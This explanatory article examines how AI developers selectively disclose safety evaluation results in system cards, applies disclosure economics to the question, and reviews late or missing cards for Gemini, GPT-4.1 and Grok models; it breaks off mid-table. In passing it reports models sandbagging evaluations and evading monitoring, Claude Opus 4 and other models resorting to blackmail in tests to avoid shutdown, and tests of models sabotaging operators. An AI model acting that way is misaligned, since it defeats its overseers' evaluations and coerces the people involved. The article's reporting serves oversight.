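# Selective disclosure of evaluation results in AI system cards and model documentation

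## What system cards report and who decides

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Before releasing a model, they usually test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for bad behavior, such as deceiving its users. They report the results in a system card, or model card, a document published with the model that also describes its known limits and safeguards. The developer chooses which results to include, how much detail to give and when to publish.

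Selective disclosure means publishing only some of the evaluation evidence one holds, chosen by someone who knows the results or has a stake in them. It can happen without any false statement. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, argues for better model cards but concedes that developers have reasons to look good and may disclose selectively. It treats this as a general problem of governing through information.

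Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) so that people choosing between models could compare fairness and inclusion along with the usual performance scores. Their two examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. They intended the cards to be short, a page or two according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). By contrast, the card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, has 319 pages.

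### The documents

A developer's safety framework underlies its system cards. The framework is a standing policy on which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, for instance, covers a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 covers a model that could substitute for the few world-leading specialists a team would need to make a novel one.

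A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much catastrophic risk its models pose, and it covers several models at once. The system card then describes what one new model changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on September 1, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards. The company rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions, as "low rather than very low". It refers readers to its August risk report for the reasons, so someone who reads only the card learns what the new model changes and sees a sketch of the argument.

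OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards, addenda and dated updates as separate items. The entry for GPT-6.1 Terra is an addendum to the card for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra. Some models have come out before such a document, or without one.

### The tests

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates two things that a safety test can measure: what a model is able to do, and its propensity to do it. Most of the tests in current cards fall under one of these kinds:

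- Capability benchmarks measure ordinary usefulness. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields.
- Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model could help cause severe harm. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, Anthropic reports a score of 0.58 for Mythos 5.1, against an average of 0.221 for human experts.
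- Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who do not. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gave seven PhD chemists the model and three others only the internet, and outside experts graded their work on a novel chemical agent.
- Red-teaming puts people or programs to work on making a model misbehave or defeating its safeguards. In one exercise in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attackers adjusted their approach after each answer, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attempts.
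- Propensity tests measure what a model tends to do. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its system for flagging serious misaligned behavior went off about half as often as for the previous model.

A score also depends on which version of the model the testers used. Developers save many fixed versions, called snapshots, during training. Some are "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, which are useful because a model that refuses dangerous questions will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. Results from before safety training and safeguards are called pre-mitigation, and those from afterward are called post-mitigation.

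Results also depend on elicitation, the effort spent on getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra attempts, computation or fine-tuning. OpenAI's *GPT 5 6 August Updates* reports that the company ran safety tests at the lowest level of reasoning, because most use happens there, and capability tests on the same models at the highest, to find an upper bound. Each choice suits its purpose, but the two sets of numbers describe the models under different conditions, and a reader who misses the sentence about settings could easily combine them.

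### From test plan to publication

Developers first choose which tests to run. Anthropic writes that it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Its own staff ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Outside evaluators also tested some versions, and their findings informed the decision to launch.

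Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training. It bases its final judgment on the version it plans to release and on the trend leading up to it, but the figures in the card come from the final snapshots unless the text says otherwise. Even a careful card therefore reports only some of the data behind the company's judgment. This isn't sinister, and a card with every score from every snapshot would be unreadable.

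The next step is interpreting the results, which is less mechanical than the word "threshold" suggests. For CB-1, Anthropic ran two long virology tasks and set 0.80 as the score it would consider notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. It also beat the expert average on the virology questions. A third test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening by DNA-synthesis companies. The model met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, while even the "low concern" level required all ten. Anthropic had no formula for combining these results, but concluded that the model "may cross the CB-1 threshold" and applied the corresponding safeguards.

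In the June card, Anthropic says that subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the material goes to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes "the ultimate determination" of how the new model bears on the existing risk analysis.

Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who has worked through many system cards, puts it more bluntly in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz thinks this mostly produces good decisions and agrees that the new model falls short of CB-2, but wants to know what score would have counted as reaching it. The sharper disagreement is over a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. In its June and September cards, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached this threshold, partly because it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of its own AI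 progress attributable to AI. Mowshowitz notes that days before the November review, the evaluation group METR put the acceleration of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. That is close enough to a doubling that the conclusion depends heavily on who interprets the estimate.

The developer also writes the policy it uses to judge its results, and can revise it, but it does not always use that power to reach the convenient answer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra had come near the Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. A developer in that position could change the threshold. OpenAI instead ran further evaluations and announced in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model met the threshold, the first it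 had placed at that level.

Editing is the last stage, and it continues after publication. Anthropic intends to drop the DNA-screening test from future cards because it increasingly doubts that the scores show much about whether the designs would work in biology. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads) because recent models scored close to the maximum. Developers also revise cards they have already published. Within three weeks of the Astra card's publication on September 3, 2026, OpenAI had removed a plot that it thought confusing and corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations that it had misconfigured. It recorded both changes in a log at the top of the card, so readers know there is an earlier version to ask for.

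### Planned, run and reported

Some evidence can drop out at each of these steps. The evaluations a developer reports are a subset of those it ran, which are a subset of those it planned. (A test tried on a whim counts as planned once someone decides to try it.) Suppose a developer plans ten tests and, for each, sets a score that would be cause for alarm.

| Test | Run? | Result | In the card? |
|---|---|---|---|
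| 1 to 5 | Yes | Below the alarm level | Yes |
| 6 and 7 | Yes | Above the alarm level | No |
| 8 | Yes | None usable: the grading software failed | No |
| 9 | No: the team ran out of time | None | No |
| 10 | No: staff thought it would change nothing | None | No |

The card reports five tests, all with reassuring results, and every number in it is true. The developer knows that two of its seven usable results were alarming. A reader cannot tell that tests 6 and 7 exist, that test 8 broke, or that the developer planned tests 9 and 10 but never ran them. The card omits the denominator, which is the total number of attempts, runs or evaluations from which a reported result is drawn. Here the denominator is eight counting the tests run, or ten counting the tests planned. A second developer who planned, ran and published only five tests could publish the same card.

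Under the definition above, leaving out test 8 is selective disclosure just as leaving out tests 6 and 7 is, even though broken grading software is a good reason to withhold a score. The term applies whatever the motive. Outsiders can't tell a good reason from a bad one, because the result is missing from the card either way. If the card said that three results were unpublished, readers would at least know that something was missing, though not what it was.

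Three other failures produce a similarly reassuring card but need different remedies. One is false reporting, such as printing a safe score for test 6. An auditor with the raw data could catch this by checking the number, but every number in the selective card would pass the same check. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, gives a realistic example of selective reporting in which a developer publishes only post-mitigation results, making the model appear less dangerous than it might be if someone bypassed the safeguards.

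In 9 and 10, the developer never ran the test, so it has no result to disclose, and the remedy is more testing. The distinction is less clear if staff cancel a test because an early snapshot of the model did alarmingly well on it, since they then have some evidence from that early run.

The third failure comes from the model, which may sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. If a model sandbags on test 3, the developer can publish all its results and still unknowingly mislead readers. OpenAI reports that Astra can sandbag without being caught in experiments where testers push it to evade monitoring. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 in internal use found no sandbagging. These findings are compatible, since the first concerns what a model can do under instruction and the second concerns what monitors caught. But the first is a reason not to rely too heavily on the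 second.

### Length and completeness

The public record is large. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words for the newsletter Free Systems. The 22 documents average about 21,600 words, but they put the average for system cards alone at about 30,700. Anthropic's are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest is the Astra card, which Free Systems' *Model Cards* site lists at 28,000 words, below the average for system cards.

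A word count measures only the innermost of the three sets, the tests a developer reports. It grows when the developer says more about those tests, and is unaffected by how many others it ran. Much of the length has little to do with danger. Going by its table of contents, Anthropic's September card gives about forty pages to ordinary capabilities and about sixteen to chemical and biological evaluations. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* warns of "safetywashing", in which an organization appears safe by disclosing information or meeting formal metrics that do little for actual safety.

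Comparing developers' cards is of limited help. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards report dozens of quantitative tests and others a handful, and that two developers who use the same benchmark may run it with different tools or on different subsets of tasks. In a review of another OpenAI card, *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz remarks that it lacks many things found in an Anthropic card. This difference in coverage does not show whether OpenAI never ran the missing tests or ran them and did not publish the results.

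A very long system card also strains the attention of the readers most likely to notice a gap. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card* is a review by someone who routinely reads these documents, yet the card's 319 pages forced the reviewer to "skip over various things". Software can read every page, but only of what developers publish. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a tool that gathers evaluation results from many public sources into one format, and lists among its limits that it covers only what can be derived from the published record. In the ten-test example, the tool would find the same five results that a human reader would.

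## What a reader can infer when a result is missing

Economists in the early 1980s studied a version of this problem in which a seller knows how good a product is and chooses how much to tell buyers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, both concluded that a seller who cannot lie will disclose everything, even if no law requires it, because buyers will assume the worst about whatever is missing. If this argument held for system cards, the developer in the ten-test example would gain nothing by leaving out tests 6 and 7, because readers would assume the results were bad.

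### Why silence should give a developer away

In Grossman's example, a seller has a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples and may put any true label on it, or none. If there is no label, a buyer can infer that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three". A label saying "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". By the same logic, if a system card says only that a model is below a capability threshold, a reader would infer that it is just below.

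Put in terms of system cards, the argument needs these premises:

- The developer has a result, and readers know that it has one.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- Whatever the developer publishes is true, though it may be vague, and readers can check it.
- The developer wants its model to look safe, and readers know this too.
- Readers work out which developers would stay silent, and judge silence accordingly.

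Suppose each developer has tested how much its model helps with biological weapons, and the result is one of five equally common risk levels, from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). If nobody published, readers would assume every model is at the average level, 3. Models at levels 1 and 2 would then look riskier than they are, so their developers publish. Only results at levels 3 to 5 remain unpublished, and the same reasoning applies to them.

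| Levels still silent | What readers assume about silence | Who now gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 4 | Level 3 |
| 4, 5 | 4.5 | Level 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody |

At the end only level 5 is silent, and readers learn as much from its silence as they would from a published result. Developers and readers who can think the argument through will start at the last row, without going through the rounds in real time.

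Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism" and shows that it leads to full disclosure even when the seller has many pieces of data and can reveal or conceal each one. Grossman was interested in the legal implication that, if the premises hold, requiring disclosure adds nothing to a ban on lying.

### Whether the test exists

Milgrom acknowledges that the argument rests on a strong assumption, which is in effect that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." Readers of a system card cannot verify this, because they usually don't know which tests the developer ran.

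Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information when releasing it would not hurt their firm's future earnings. One answer, as Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any information to release. Managers with nothing to report can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and appear to have nothing to report.

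The model is easy to work through with numbers. Let safety scores be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores safer. Readers think there is a chance *q* that a developer ran the test. Developers that ran it publish if they score above some cutoff *T* and otherwise stay silent. The silent developers are then a mixture:

- Some never ran the test. They make up 1 − *q* of all developers, and their models would score 50 on average.
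- Others ran it and scored below *T*. They make up *q* × *T*/100 of all developers, and their average score is *T*/2.

Readers cannot tell these apart, so they give every silent developer the average of the mixture. A developer scoring exactly *T* must do equally well by publishing or by staying silent, which means that the average has to equal *T*:

*T* = [50(1 − *q*) + *qT*²/200] / [(1 − *q*) + *qT*/100]

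Multiplying out and collecting terms gives:

(1 − *q*)(50 − *T*) = *qT*²/200

With *q* at 50%, this becomes *T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, so *T* = −100 + √20,000, or about 41.4. With *q* at 90%, it becomes 9*T*² + 200*T* − 10,000 = 0, so *T* = (−200 + √400,000)/18, or about 24.0.

The same model gives the chance that a developer who reports no result is hiding one, and the chance that the developer's AI model is dangerous. If a score below 20 counts as dangerous, 20% of all AI models are dangerous.

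| Chance that the developer ran the test | Developers scoring below this stay silent | Share of silent developers hiding a result | Share of silent developers whose model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41.4 | 29% | 28% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 68% | 63% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 90% | 92% |

If readers think there is a 50% chance that a developer ran the test, a missing result is weak evidence. It raises the probability that the model is dangerous only from 20% to 28%, and most developers who report nothing have no result to hide. If readers put the chance at 90%, a missing result is a serious warning. But even at 99%, the worst developers benefit from withholding their results, because readers assume a score of 9 when the actual score might be 2.

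These figures also depend on the doubtful assumption that the decision to run a test is unrelated to how the AI model would score. If developers skip tests they expect to go badly, untested models are worse than average, and readers should be more suspicious than the figures suggest.

Broken tests also make bad results easier to hide. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product test occasionally gives an inconclusive result, and finds that a seller with a bad result will then stay silent and buyers will think somewhat better of the product than it deserves. In the ten-test example, the grading software failed on test 8, which makes it harder for a reader to infer that the missing results from tests 6 and 7 were bad.

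Anything that helps readers learn which tests exist makes it harder to hide poor results. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye used a later model to show that the cutoff for disclosure falls steadily as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. This is the theoretical case for registering evaluations before running them.

Safety frameworks give readers some idea of how much disclosure to expect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on their commitments to share evaluation results, and the scores ran from 0% to 77%. Anthropic scored highest, for promising summaries to the public and fuller disclosure to others. OpenAI scored 64%. Google DeepMind scored 43%, mostly for "aiming" to tell governments about certain serious risks, and had not committed to publishing results. A missing result is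 therefore more suspicious in an Anthropic card than in a Google DeepMind one, because Anthropic promised more. None of the 12 committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression, so silence about outside testing is hard to interpret in any of their cards.

### What publishing costs

Grossman limited his argument to facts that a seller can communicate and a buyer can check with almost no effort or expense, such as the number of oranges in a box. He contrasted these with a doctor's contributions to the study of ulcers, which might take four years of medical school to explain to a patient. The doctor could simply say, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but that claim is impossible to verify. Results on biological weapons are much more like the ulcer research, because they are hard to explain to readers and hard for readers to check.

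Publishing a dangerous capability evaluation takes staff time, can help competitors, and may give useful details to attackers. Smith's lecture includes a model from a 1983 paper by Verrecchia in which disclosure has a fixed cost *c*. Suppose scores use the same 0 to 100 scale and readers know that every developer ran the test. A developer at the cutoff score *T* gets *T* − *c* by publishing and *T*/2, the average score of those below it, by staying silent. These are equal when *T* = 2*c*. If publishing is as bad for a developer as losing 10 points of perceived safety, every developer scoring below 20 stays silent.

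Disclosure costs therefore lead firms to withhold results even when everybody knows the results exist. Smith notes a common criticism of this model, that the cost should depend on the content of the disclosure. The criticism is fairly strong for AI, because a finding that a model gave real help with a weapon may be both the most alarming result and the riskiest to describe.

Readers' attention is also limited. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only *k* pieces of data out of a larger number. The seller reports the *k* most favorable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This keeps the buyer from being fooled, but only because the buyer knows how many pieces there were. Suppose a developer's scores on separate tests are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and it shows readers the best five. Those five will average about 50 if it ran only five tests,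 about 73 if it ran ten, and about 94 if it ran fifty, even though the model is equally safe in all three cases. A reader who doesn't know how many tests were run can't correct for this.

The argument also depends on disclosures being truthful. A buyer can open the box and count the oranges, but someone reading a system card seldom has the model snapshot, prompts and tools needed to reproduce a score. Legal penalties for deception and tests by outsiders help deter or detect false scores. Where they are weak, the argument fails at its first step, because a developer with an excellent result can't distinguish itself by publishing it if one with a terrible result can publish the same number.

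### Whether readers are suspicious enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the argument in a laboratory experiment designed to satisfy its other premises. In each round, one player (the sender) privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a second player (the receiver), but could not lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the receiver guessed high. Disclosure was free and everyone knew that the sender had a number, so according to the theory, only a sender with a 1 had no reason to show it.

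Senders disclosed favorable numbers and withheld unfavorable ones. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about missing numbers unless they got repeated feedback. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they correctly expected too little skepticism.

With the five risk levels, even a few trusting readers can make silence the better choice for developers of the riskiest models. Suppose 20% of readers assume that a silent developer's model is average, at level 3, while the rest reason correctly. A developer at level 5 then stays silent, because its average rating is 4.6 instead of the 5 it would get by publishing. Developers at level 4 still publish, because 4 is better than 4.6. If 60% of readers are trusting, developers at levels 4 and 5 both stay silent and get an average rating of 3.6.

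It is uncertain how far the experiment applies to system cards. Reviewers such as Mowshowitz read many cards and ask about gaps, so they are probably warier than a typical laboratory participant. But readers of system cards mostly lack the feedback that taught receivers in the experiment to be skeptical. A player who guesses 3 can find out at the end of a round that the number was 1, while a reader who assumes that a missing result is harmless may never find out whether they were right.

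### Are open developers punished?

A developer might reply that the theory gets the incentives backward, because in practice critics and journalists use a bad result against the developer that published it, while competitors that published nothing look better.

The best-known example comes from May 2025, when Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, took the story from the company's own safety report. Four days later Fortune (2025), which had also run Nolan's article, raised concerns about "fear-mongering headlines" that left out the artificial setting of such tests. It quoted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who said the people who need this information are a small minority trying to keep track of the technology. However, a developer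 cannot publish for that minority alone.

Anthropic then ran a similar test on 16 leading models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. *Anthropic says most AI models, not just Claude, will resort to blackmail* reports that the behavior was widespread. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and the other developers may never have run such a test themselves. Still, their silence had not meant that their models were free of the problem. Anyone who concluded in May that Claude was unusually dangerous had, like the laboratory receivers, mistakenly given silent developers the benefit of the doubt.

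More recently, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. The investigation came amid scrutiny of "previously undisclosed" incidents, according to Walker (2026) in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, so it looks at least as much like a penalty for keeping quiet about incidents as a warning to developers against admitting to them.

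*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that developers may be more willing to let outside evaluators conduct a review inside the company if the findings stay private. But it notes that outsiders then could not judge the review's scope, quality or conclusions, and that the developer would feel no public pressure to fix serious problems. One remedy it considers is to let the developer correct errors and request redactions within a fixed time, while the evaluators keep editorial control.

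The penalty is plausible, and the headlines were real, but this evidence doesn't measure lost customers or revenue. Anthropic kept publishing detailed cards after the blackmail story. The simple models also leave out rewards for candor. Smith observes that company managers often disclose bad news, perhaps to build a reputation for being forthcoming or to avoid lawsuits. The objection is strongest when only one developer publishes results for a given test. If all of them did, a journalist could compare the results instead of singling out the developer that published first.

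### Reading a gap in a system card

How much a reader can infer from a missing result depends mainly on how likely the result is to exist. Suppose a developer reported a cheap test for its last three models, its safety framework calls for the test, and the newest card omits it without comment. The 90% row is then roughly a reasonable guide, and readers should suspect a bad result. If the missing test is an expensive uplift trial that the developer has never promised to run, even the 50% row may overstate the grounds for suspicion.

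A missing result is less informative when the developer gives a believable reason for omitting it. Anthropic announced in advance that it would drop its DNA-screening test and said why, so readers will be able to infer much less from the test's absence in the next card than they could from an unexplained gap, though the absence won't prove that the scores were good.

A missing result is also a poor guide to how bad the score was. In the 90% case, the withheld scores average 12, but any one of them could be anywhere between 0 and 24, and nearly a third of the developers that report no result have no score at all. A missing result can justify asking a developer whether it ran the test, but not announcing that the model failed.

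A developer's later behavior sometimes reveals that it withheld a result. In *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, Jung and Kwon (1988) considered investors who learn bad news about a firm from another source. If the managers then release information that is less bad than investors feared, investors can conclude that the managers had been withholding it. Similarly, if an outside group published an alarming test of a model and the developer responded the next day with a milder result of its own, dated before the system card, readers could conclude that the developer had left that result out of the card.

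## Models released without safety documentation, or before it

When a developer releases a model with no system card, outsiders can't tell which tests it ran, or whether it ran any. The newsletter Transformer made this complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro in its 2025 article *Google breaks its promises*, writing that without a card, "we have no idea if Google actually did any safety evaluations".

Documentation here means any published account of a model's safety tests, whatever its title. It can fall short in these ways:

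- It is missing if the public can use a model and the developer has published no such account.
- It is late if the account appears after the public can use the model.
- It is partial if the developer leaves whole parts of the account for a later document, or covers only some of the versions on offer.

A model released without documentation may receive it later. Gemini 2.5 Pro had none for about three weeks after its release, then a short model card, and then a longer report in June.

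A missing card is selective disclosure only if the developer has results to withhold. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, so by its own account it had results to withhold.

### What counts as a release

Developers widen access to their models in stages. Employees usually get a model first. The company may then offer the public a version labeled "experimental" or "preview", add the model to an app, or sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build it into their own software. General availability, when the developer presents the model as finished, often comes last. For example, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offered Grok 4.5 through its API and coding tools and planned to add it to its consumer apps later.

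In August 2025, 60 British legislators asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). This rule is sensible because people can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product. It counts public previews and API access as releases, but not announcements. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced Google's new flagship model on September 30, 2026, as "rolling out soon". Kavukcuoglu opened it to everyone in a second post on October 13, the same date as the model card. The card looks on time when measured from general access, but two weeks late when measured from the announcement.

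### What developers promised

The complaints of 2025 rest mostly on voluntary pledges, which Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, quote at length. At a White House meeting in July 2023, Google and other leading companies promised to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to cover:

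- safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities as far as it was responsible to disclose them
- significant limitations on what the model is suitable for
- effects on societal risks such as bias
- the results of red-teaming done to see whether the model is fit to release.

In October 2023, Google also signed up to a G7 code of conduct that calls for public reports on capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, it made similar promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and also promised to explain how outsiders, such as governments, take part in assessing risk. The Seoul commitments exempt information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Companies were still to share the more detailed information with their home governments.

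None of the quoted promises sets a deadline, so a developer that publishes a safety report three months after launch can say it has kept its word. Critics can object that the report is of little use once millions of people have the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* concluded that the commitments in companies' own policies are also often too vague for outsiders to determine whether a company has kept them.

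### Four disputed releases in 2025

In early 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. According to Nolan and Kahn, OpenAI published the system card weeks later. Their report includes no explanation from the company.

Google's delay drew far more attention. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and advertised that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which made it hard to argue that the White House pledge didn't apply. On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". On April 16 the company published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in which it promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 series became generally available, and separate reports on dangerous capability evaluations, including one "coming soon".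 A longer report appeared in late June, about three months after the public first got access to the model.

Google explained that the model was not yet finished. Gülen (2025) reports in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models that have left the "experimental" stage. Google DeepMind's list of model cards still reflects this practice. It has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro, and Google explains in a footnote that it released that model only as an experiment. A spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

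The British legislators disagreed. In a letter published by the activist group PauseAI, they called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They also objected that the April card had no substantive detail on outside testing, and that Google would not confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had taken part. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Fortune had asked about the institute in April and got no answer.

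OpenAI published no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". According to Nolan, the argument was that OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the date given in systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*. On July 17, Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported that the model still had no system card. The card that xAI eventually published is marked "last updated" August 20. Since there may have been an earlier version, the delay was somewhere between eight days and six weeks. xAI doesn't explain it in the card.

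This delay mattered more than most because xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) names the model's expert-level knowledge of biology as the company's greatest concern. On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, the API version scored 0.60 and the web version 0.71, both around three times the human expert average. By the time the card was published, xAI had added filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons. The card covers the versions "now available to our customers", with the safeguards in place at the time of writing. If xAI strengthened those safeguards between July and August, the card's refusal rates, even if accurate for the August versions, are better than those of the model that people first used.

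### The "preview" and "not a frontier model" defenses

Google's reasoning supports publishing a short card at launch and a long report later. A preview may change within weeks, so a long report on it would take staff time and could soon be out of date. That doesn't justify publishing nothing at launch, especially when Google has already run the tests it considers necessary for release.

Google also said that it would publish its fuller reports "once per model family". According to Fortune, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, worried that this would leave out fine-tuned versions, which developers train further for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity. He pointed out that these can behave very differently from the original model. The developer also decides which models belong to the same family.

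OpenAI's defense fits the literal wording of the White House pledge, which covers only models more powerful than the state of the art. If GPT-4.1 was weaker than models OpenAI had already documented, those models' test results also give a rough upper limit on its dangerous capabilities. But the results are a much poorer guide to how often it deceives users or how easily someone can talk it out of its safeguards, because a less capable model can be worse in both respects. OpenAI was also judging its own model, and coding or mathematics benchmarks don't settle whether GPT-4.1 was worse in these ways.

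A frontier-only rule also exempts any developer slightly behind the frontier. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* described two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, as closing in on frontier performance. Under the White House wording, neither would need a report even if its developer had signed.

### xAI from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

xAI has published cards fairly regularly since Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) has the date November 17, 2025, and refers to another card for Grok 4 Fast. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) followed on April 7, 2026, and in it the company notes that the model was already available in its apps. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, according to Axios (2026), in *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5*. The Grok 4.5 card has a date of July 14, six days later.

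Sources conflict on whether Grok 4.6 launched with a system card. The model came out on August 12, 2026, when SiliconANGLE (2026) covered its benchmark scores, and its card has the same date. But a day later, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) criticized SpaceXAI for shipping a second model in a row without a card. Forkast may have missed the card, or SpaceXAI may have dated it to the launch and posted it afterward. A revision log shows changes on August 17, so an earlier version existed by then and any delay was less than five days. The changes included corrected results on four evaluations, among them tests of hacking and self-harm, so early readers may have seen wrong numbers.

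Sources also disagree about which Grok model card was the first substantial one. Campsie and colleagues call Grok 4.6 the first Grok model with any kind of extensive documentation. This is hard to reconcile with SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), which has about 22 pages and reports results on cyberattacks, biology and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Even the Grok 4 card, which has seven pages before its references, reports dangerous capability evaluations with the safeguards removed.

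SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) is about 40 pages long. Roughly 21 of those pages cover coding, office work, engineering and search, followed by 11 on safety. SpaceXAI says the card's main purpose is to detail what the model can do. The eight-page Grok 4.20 card reports how often the model tried to sabotage its operators in simulated scenarios, but the contents page of the Grok 4.6 card lists no such test. The Grok 4 card of August 2025 has the best claim to be the first substantial safety document, although it was late.

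### Google from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* gives a full account of that model's dangerous capability evaluations. Google published less about these evaluations for its next releases. In mid-2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page still listed a full report only for Gemini 3 Pro. By then Google had also released Gemini 3.1 Pro, described in the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

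Gemini 3.5 had model cards but apparently no full report. Google describes 3.5 Flash as part of the Gemini 3 series, so it would not have needed to publish a separate report under a rule of one per model family. The larger Gemini 3.5 Pro had not come out by the summer of 2026, and Google's list of model cards, which runs to November, has no entry for it. Its card is not late if nobody outside Google can use the model.

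Handy AI's *Model Drop* claimed at launch that Gemini 3.5 Flash had no safety card. Google's list dates the card May 19, 2026, and the card gives May as its publication date. Handy AI also faulted Google for not disclosing classifications under the Preparedness Framework. That framework is OpenAI's policy, so Handy AI's account deserves less trust.

Google published the full report on Gemini 4 Argon in the same month it released the model. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs past 90 pages, compared with the six pages of April 2025, and has separate sections on outside testing for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

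| Model | Public access | First safety document | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research | Early 2025 | Weeks later | Late |
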